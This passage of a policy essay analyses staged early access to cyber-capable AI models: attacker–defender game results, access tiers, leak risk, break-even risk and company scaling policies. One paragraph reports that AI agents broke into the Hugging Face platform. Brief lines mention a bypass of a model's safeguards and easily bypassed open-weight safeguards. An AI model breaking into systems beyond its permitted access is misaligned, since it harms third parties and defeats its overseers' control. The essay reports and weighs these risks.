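If both sides get the better model, the patch arrives three weeks sooner, but the exploit arrives more than four weeks sooner. The patch comes before the exploit only if the defender alone has the better model.

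Landolt and colleagues' main result is that the capability gap between attacker and defender matters more than the level both sides share. They solved the game for two flaws and a series of five models. When both sides moved from the oldest model, GPT-4o, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's score hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6 and only the defender had Mythos Preview, the defender's score improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. Withholding the model from both sides also creates no gap.

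The laboratory's best choice was a 24-week head start, which improved the defender's score by 3.48 compared with public release. Subtracting 1.2 for the delay leaves a net gain of 2.28.

### How reliable are the game's numbers?

Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances from benchmark results. When they varied the estimates according to how much the five disagreed, a head start was still the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of trials. But five roles played by one model may share the same mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

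These estimates also explain more of the result than the paper suggests. The paper attributes the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of tasks, but with the estimates for GPT-4o, the patch ships after 34.7 weeks on average and the exploit is ready after 39.3, so the defender is faster despite having more to do. The attacker is faster only with later models, because the panel judged that AI had improved most at writing exploits. If that judgement is wrong, public release is less harmful than the paper implies.

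The game makes some things too easy for the defender. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can do. In the game, an attacker with Mythos Preview takes more than three weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit, although real attackers have sometimes needed only days or hours. The paper found that this rate had little effect on the results, but weekly rounds cannot represent an exploit written within hours.

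The 24-week figure depends on the number of flaws and the weekly cost of delay, so it should not be treated as a recommendation. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks, and Glasswing's partners had thousands of flaws. Landolt and colleagues could not measure the weekly cost of delay, so they chose a value from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the whole game. For the release of Mythos Preview, some head start remained the best choice at every cost they examined.

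The game also covers only one new model from one laboratory, and it assumes the attacker never gets that model early. In practice, a rival may publish a similar model or someone may leak this one, and either would end the defenders' head start.

### How access has worked

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations on April 7, 2026. On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more from over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

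Anthropic then began giving defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on August 21 that business customers could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Security companies are building the model into their own products in the same way. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

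OpenAI has given access to more people from the start. It was already verifying individual users in April, when Glasswing admitted only organisations. In August it reorganised its programme into two tiers, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Anthropic introduced three tiers in October, with the rules set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

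| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, checking patches, responding to attacks | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced research and exploit testing | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Checking flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Individuals and organisations |
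| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Writing exploits and staging authorised break-ins | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each, after a review with the US government |

The tiers can make a large difference to which requests a model will carry out. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the Red tier, completed 95 percent of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 percent with Blue access and 1.5 percent with its ordinary safeguards. Blue access is meant for more routine defensive work, which this test did not measure.

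Defenders can also lose access suddenly. On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply quickly only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration revealed only minor, already known flaws. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview. Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of June.

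### Who did not get access at first?

IAPS noted in April that the Linux Foundation was the only known open-source participant in Glasswing. Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make control equipment for power stations and factories, appeared to be missing, although Anthropic had not published a full list. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes a troubled rollout that affected even an important US government cybersecurity agency.

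The June expansion brought in some of the missing industries, and the price has fallen. Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) for Mythos Preview after using up their free credits, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8.

A hospital that gets access to the model at a lower price still needs staff who can use it. Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations", because they run critical systems but have long spent too little on security. Anthropic's higher tiers also require background checks, managed devices and strong login protection. These rules make leaks less likely, but they exclude some of the organisations with the weakest defences. These organisations may benefit more from having a security company run the model for them.

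### How long must a head start be?

Defenders keep their head start only until attackers have a comparable model. Attackers could get one by downloading an open-weight model, and The Decoder reports that the safeguards on these models are easy to bypass. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model in June 2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models from most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. A lag of four to seven months from the launch of Glasswing would have ended between August and November 2026.

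Defenders finish in time if

a + f + i ≤ L + x.

Here *a* is how long a defender waits for access, *f* is how long it takes to find a flaw and write a patch, and *i* is how long it takes to install the patch. *L* is the rival's lag, counted from the day the first defenders get the model, and *x* is how long attackers then take to find and exploit the same flaw.

The table sets x to zero because attackers can now be very fast, and assumes that finding and patching a flaw takes 60 days. The installation times are Qualys's medians for desktop computers, for one flaw in the WebLogic application server, and for one in Cisco network equipment. The third row assumes a manufacturer that joined Glasswing in June, 56 days after the first group.

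| Machines | a + f + i | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers | 0 + 60 + 14 = 74 days | 48 days early | 139 days early |
| Application servers | 0 + 60 + 125 = 185 days | 63 days late | 28 days early |
| Network equipment | 56 + 60 + 232 = 348 days | 226 days late | 135 days late |

The installation times in this table are medians, so even a defender that finishes "early" has patched only half of the machines. If finding and patching takes 13 weeks and the rival's lag is 26 weeks, users have 13 weeks to install the patch. Judging by Qualys's figures, about 21 percent of machines would still be vulnerable after that. Lowering that share to 9 percent would take a lag of about 15 months. The real shares could be higher, because Qualys counted flaws already under attack, which people have more reason to patch quickly.

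Most of the protection from giving defenders access first comes before a patch ships, because attackers can learn from the patch with the tools they already have. This makes automatic updates especially valuable.

Finishing repairs a month sooner helps as much as delaying the rival by a month. Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted head start to China's long Covid lockdowns, which kept infections low but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people were vaccinated. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install those tools. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan recommend putting equipment that nobody can patch behind a tightly controlled firewall.

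Staged access can still help even though open-weight models eventually catch up, because developers can repeat it with each new model. If defenders can repair flaws faster than open models catch up, they can fix each new set before attackers can find it, but if repairs take longer, they will be late every time. Staged access can therefore protect web browsers for as long as closed models stay ahead, but it does little to protect old network equipment.

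### What if the trusted group leaks?

Each organisation added to an early-access programme could leak the model. Suppose each has a 0.1 percent chance a month of doing so, and the planned head start is six months. With 50 organisations, the combined hazard rate is 0.05 a month, and the chance of no leak in six months is e^(−0.3), or 74 percent. With 200 organisations, it is 30 percent. The expected head start falls from 5.2 months to 3.5, although four times as many organisations benefit from it. Widening access is still worthwhile if the new members protect enough people, as Anthropic's June group might. Anthropic estimated that, for most members of that group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

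The damage from a leak depends on what is stolen, because a developer can cancel a stolen password but cannot recall stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Glasswing members use the model through Anthropic's own service or a cloud provider's, so a careless member is more likely to lose a password than the weights. Members can also leak their findings, as someone apparently did with the PHP flaws in October. Giving customers only patches and alerts, as Anthropic has done since August, makes the model harder to misuse, but a stolen list of unpatched flaws would still help an attacker.

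A model with fewer safeguards can also do harm even if it isn't leaked. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, OpenAI acknowledges the risk that people will misuse the model and the risk that the model itself will behave in misaligned ways. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that when OpenAI widened access in August, it was still investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

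### Who should choose the defenders?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Outsiders also struggle to check a developer's claims about a model they cannot use. Schneier and Raghavan mention speculation that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. The R Street Institute argues that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the best tools, the longer they stay exposed.

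IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* recommends that governments run their own programmes, partly because classified intelligence gives them a better understanding of threats. But the government-ordered suspension in June cut off defenders along with everyone else. According to Anthropic, the order included no detailed explanation of the security concern. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind.

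The case for an independent body is strongest where access affects competition. Few people would object to giving the maintainers of a widely used operating system early access to repair it. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both Glasswing launch partners, sell security products. If customers move to them because they had the best model months before smaller rivals did, early access will have permanently changed the market, even though it was meant as a temporary safety measure.

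## How should one decide when the later fall in risk is uncertain?

People can often watch the early rise in risk as it happens, but the later fall is a forecast, and the forecasters tend to gain from release. In April 2026, the predictions that AI would eventually make software safer came from Anthropic, which sells the models, and Google Cloud, which sells defences. They may be right, but a decision-maker needs a procedure that doesn't depend on trusting them:

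1. Fix the comparison path. Write down what would happen without the release, including what rivals would do and when.
2. Estimate the hazard rate on both paths, with a range for each number.
3. Choose the measure that fits the harm, such as total risk or peak risk, before seeing the results.
4. Find the break-even date, and name the people who have to keep making repairs until then.
5. Vary the assumptions one at a time, and note which changes reverse the choice.
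6. Set conditions for stopping, with dates, before the release.

### How likely must the fall be?

In the 30-year example, withholding the capability leaves the hazard rate at 1 percent a year, while deployment raises it to 5 percent for 2 years and then lowers it to 0.2 percent. If the fall never comes and the rate returns to 1 percent, total risk with deployment is 2 × 0.05 + 28 × 0.01 = 0.38. The chance of escaping the harm is then 68.4 percent, compared with 74.1 percent for withholding and 85.6 percent if the fall does come. Let p be the chance that it comes. Deployment is the better choice if

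0.856p + 0.684(1 − p) > 0.741,

which requires p to be above about 33 percent. A one-in-three chance is enough because success adds 11.5 percentage points to the chance of escape, while failure takes away only 5.7.

The 33 percent figure is fragile, as the table shows by changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of the fall that deployment needs |
|---|---|
| None | 33 percent |
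| The early hazard rate is 3 percent, not 5 | 16 percent |
| The early hazard rate is 10 percent | 79 percent |
| The dangerous period lasts 4 years, not 2 | 75 percent |
| A successful fall reaches only 0.5 percent, not 0.2 | 55 percent |
| If the fall fails, the rate stays at 2 percent, not 1 | 66 percent |
| The measure is expected years free of the harm | 75 percent |
| Only the first 10 years count | Even certainty is not enough |

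A developer who puts the chance of a later fall in risk at 60 percent should deploy in only three of these eight cases. Changing the measure matters as much as doubling the length of the dangerous period.

### Would a rival release it anyway?

In the comparison path so far, nobody else releases the capability. Suppose instead that a rival is certain to release it a year later. Withholding it then gives the world one more year at 1 percent risk, followed by the same dangerous period.

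| | Deploy now | Wait, and the rival deploys in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape if the fall comes | 85.6 percent | 84.9 percent |
| Chance of escape if it does not | 68.4 percent | 68.4 percent |

If the options are compared by the chance of escape, deploying now is never worse, however unlikely the later fall in risk is. The 33 percent requirement no longer applies, but most of the benefit is also lost, because deploying now gains at most 0.7 percentage points.

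Good use of the extra year can easily outweigh that gain. If defenders prepare well enough to cut the dangerous period from two years to one, waiting gives an 89.0 percent chance of escape if risk later falls and 71.2 percent if it doesn't. Both chances are higher than with immediate release, even though the rival's release is certain.

"Someone else will do it" is therefore a factual claim that needs evidence, because it can reverse the decision. A developer who thinks the fall in risk has a 20 percent chance of coming should withhold the capability if there is no rival. If a rival will either release it in a year or never do so, the developer should deploy only if the chance of the rival's release is above about 94 percent. A vague sense that competitors are close doesn't justify that much confidence.

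Useful evidence about when a rival would release the same capability, and how safely, would include its working system, its past release dates and the safeguards it is likely to use. The measured lag of open-weight models behind the leading models, recently four to seven months, is a reasonable starting estimate for capabilities that many laboratories are pursuing, but a poor guide to rare discoveries such as differential cryptanalysis, which stayed secret for sixteen years. The developer should also ask whether its own release would speed the rival up. If two companies each release a tool because they expect the other to, neither release was inevitable, and an agreement between them would change the expected risk both with and without a release.

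### What do company frameworks compare a model with?

Some AI companies already have rules for this argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean the argument that a model's risks are relatively lower given the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. An earlier version committed the company to keeping its models' risk acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful developers paused alone.

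If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its policy now requires it to describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and its own efforts to get governments to act. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy's February version, notes that the company's regular Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Assessing both is useful because overall risk can be large even when marginal risk is small.

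When the uncertainty is about rivals, however, the burden of proof falls mostly on the case for delay. Anthropic commits to delaying a model that could automate AI research if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have such a model have strong safety measures. Neither commitment applies when the evidence is unclear, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In the 94 percent example, by contrast, doubt about the rival was a reason to wait.

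Under OpenAI's rule, the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it was new, but an actual release is much better evidence than an expected one.

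The two companies also use different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on "net new" harms, which people could not have caused in the same way with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A fixed baseline keeps small increases in risk from accumulating unnoticed. If ten successive models each raise the hazard rate by 10 percent over what is already available, none looks very dangerous, but together they multiply the rate by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. A fixed baseline does not replace a comparison path, though, because it leaves out what rivals will do next.

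Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, and those benefits can include the company's ability to contribute to safety research. But the policy does not require a forecast of when the benefits will arrive, or a later check on whether they did, so a promised fall in risk could help justify a release even if no deadline is set for it. OpenAI's capability thresholds depend on the harm a model could enable and are not adjusted for repairs it might lead to later. That approach is safer when forecasts of the fall in risk are unreliable, but it could delay a tool that would have protected people.

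### What if the next model arrives too soon?

A single release has years in which to repay its early danger, but a stronger model may arrive before defenders have absorbed the last one. Suppose every new model raises the hazard rate to 5 percent for two years, after which it falls to 0.2 percent until the next model. Each rise adds 4.8 percentage points for two years, an area of 0.096. With one release every T years, each stretch of T years contains one such area, so the average hazard rate is

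0.002 + 0.096 / T.

| Years between releases | Average hazard rate | Chance of escape over 30 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0 percent a year | 74 percent |
| 6 | 1.8 percent a year | 58 percent |
| 2 | 5.0 percent a year | 22 percent |
| 1 | 9.8 percent a year | 5 percent |

With 12 years between releases, the average risk is the same as for withholding. Twelve years is also the break-even time for a single release, because each model's later fall in risk has to offset its initial rise before the next rise starts. With two years between releases, the hazard rate stays at its peak. In the last row the rises overlap, and the calculation assumes that they add up.

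Actual intervals are much shorter than 12 years. Mythos Preview had a successor within about two months, while some machines in Qualys's data were still unpatched after a year.

Frequent releases do less harm if each rise in risk is smaller than the last. If each rise had half the area of the one before, their total would stay below 0.192, however many models were released. Chauvin expects later models to find fewer old flaws, which could make later rises smaller, but there is no decline yet in the Firefox searches. A model with a new skill, such as moving through a victim's network unaided, could also cause another full-sized rise.

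Forecasts of a later fall in risk are also hard to test when a new model raises risk before the rise from the last one has passed. If risk is still high two years after a release, the developer can blame the newest model and say the promised fall is still coming. A new release should therefore not reset the deadline for the fall promised with an earlier one.

### A full break-even calculation

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) applies most of this procedure to a real question. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year, delaying both the benefits and the start of the dangerous period.

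In a simplified version, a parent cares about a child and a future grandchild. A year of science exposes the child to one more dangerous year, with an added chance d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. Only the grandchild gains, because science takes so long to pay off. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime well-being by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through longer life. Science is worth continuing if

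2d < 0.125 percent + 0.261 percent,

so the break-even value of d is about 0.19 percent a year.

The full model covers the whole world and adds realistic delays. The danger begins after about 15 years, but the average person waits 74 years for the benefits, because research takes 20 years to become technology and the technology takes another 54 to reach them. Clancy also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world will change too much for past trends to be a guide, which gives distant benefits less weight. The break-even value then falls to between 0.13 and 0.15 percent a year, depending on how the model treats health. For comparison, covid-19 killed roughly 0.13 percent of the world's population in 2021.

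To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used a tournament in which superforecasters (people with strong records on short-term questions) debated long-run risks with subject experts. The superforecasters' median answers imply an added death risk of 0.0021 percent a year, and the biosecurity experts' imply 0.0385 percent. Even the experts' figure is less than a third of the break-even value, so the benefits of faster science outweigh these deaths.

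The result can reverse if an engineered virus could end civilisation. The superforecasters' answers imply an extinction risk of about 0.00016 percent a year, and the experts' answers about 0.023 percent. In the version with more realistic health effects, pausing science becomes the better choice if the future lost to extinction is worth more than a certain number of years of the world's present well-being. That threshold is about 19,000 years using the superforecasters' figure and 95 years using the experts'. The decision then depends mostly on which forecasters to trust and how much the distant future matters.

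Clancy's comparison path matters just as much. If scientists have already published the knowledge that attackers need, pausing science no longer delays the danger. Continuing then adds no risk, so science is worth doing at any level of d short of certain death.

The main calculation also leaves out the possibility that science will make the world safer later. Clancy considers it separately, and the forecasts offer some support for it. The table shows the implied annual chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, if civilisation otherwise continues much as it is.

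| Forecasters | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04 percent | 0.06 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.18 percent | 0.41 percent | 0.13 percent |

The experts forecast a rise in risk followed by a fall, while the superforecasters forecast a slight but lasting rise. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and Clancy regards the forecast of a rise and fall as weak evidence because people in each group disagreed widely.

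Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, partly because experts' middle estimates in an earlier study implied about 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, and there was apparently only one. Clancy gives the experts a 25 percent chance of being right. If they are, Clancy sees a 50 percent chance that the pace of science still affects when the danger starts, and a 50 percent chance that faster science would not also end it sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. Clancy accepts that even a 6 percent chance could be reason enough to decide against faster science if the loss were large enough.

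### What is waiting worth?

A decision-maker who is unsure whether risk will fall later may be able to find out more before acting. In the 30-year example, suppose p is 50 percent and a one-year study would show for certain whether the fall will come. The developer could wait a year, then deploy only if the study shows that it will. That gives a 79.5 percent chance of escape, compared with 77.0 percent for deploying now and 74.1 percent for withholding. The study is worth the delay if the developer is less than about 89 percent sure of the fall beforehand. A study that is right only 80 percent of the time would give a 77.8 percent chance of escape, which is still slightly better than deploying now.

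Waiting is more valuable when a release is hard to undo. In the case where a failed release leaves the hazard rate at 2 percent, deployment needs a 66 percent chance of success. If the developer could withdraw the capability after two years and bring the rate back to 1 percent, a 33 percent chance would be enough. A company keeps some ability to withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but loses that ability if it publishes the weights.

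Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, analyse the value of waiting for a whole economy. A new technology makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. An industry should adopt the technology when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss,

where μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The loss covers both the lasting damage and the output forgone.

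In their example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent a year and η is 50 percent, so the yearly gain must exceed 0.5 percent of the loss. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so after 20 years without one, μ is about 8 percent and the required gain is about 0.2 percent of the loss. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, then under their formula only 3 percent of industries adopt the new one by year 20, 29 percent by year 30, and all of them soon after year 40.

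In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption of a new technology that grows at 3.8 percent a year should take almost 60 years. If the technology grows faster, adoption should be slower, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it and a short delay loses little compared with its long-run value. Companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or letting low-risk industries go ahead while high-risk ones wait until a set date.

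In this model, the estimated chance of a disaster falls over time, but adopting the technology doesn't make anyone safer. Society also learns equally fast however many industries adopt it, so waiting is always informative. That assumption doesn't fit a flaw-finding tool well, because a year without the tool reveals little about how fast hospitals would install its patches. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might speed up learning, and they suggest studying limited experiments. Staged access can be such an experiment. For example, a developer could give the tool to 20 hospitals and measure how long their repairs take before deciding on a wider release.

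Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A study with a fixed end date limits the danger of waiting, provided that someone has decided beforehand how to respond to each possible result.

### Conditions for stopping

A stopping condition should govern decisions that are still open, such as widening access or releasing a stronger model. It needs a measure, a threshold, a date and a consequence.

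Suppose a developer releases a tool to a limited group and initially thinks there is a 33 percent chance that risk will fall. Once the dangerous period ends, the 100 banks in the earlier example would together have one break-in every five years if risk falls and one a year if it does not. If the next two years pass without a break-in, the developer should raise its estimate to about 71 percent. Three break-ins in those two years should lower it to about 2 percent. Following 1,000 similar banks would provide as much evidence in about ten weeks, which is more useful when new models appear every few months.

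This works only for harms that happen often enough to count. For a single catastrophe with the same hazard rates, a year without one raises the estimate only from 33.3 to 33.5 percent. A developer who cites the absence of disaster has therefore given almost no evidence of safety. Conditions for rare harms have to use earlier signs, such as near misses, the share of machines still unpatched, or how often a skilled team can break into a typical hospital.

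The developer should also decide in advance what to do if the data are missing or unclear. The fall in risk is the uncertain part of the case for release, so the sensible default is to assume it has not happened and hold back the next release. Someone other than the developer should judge whether risk has fallen, because the developer loses money by waiting. Anthropic already bars organisations with a financial stake in the company from serving as external reviewers of its Risk Reports, and the same rule would suit whoever makes this judgement.
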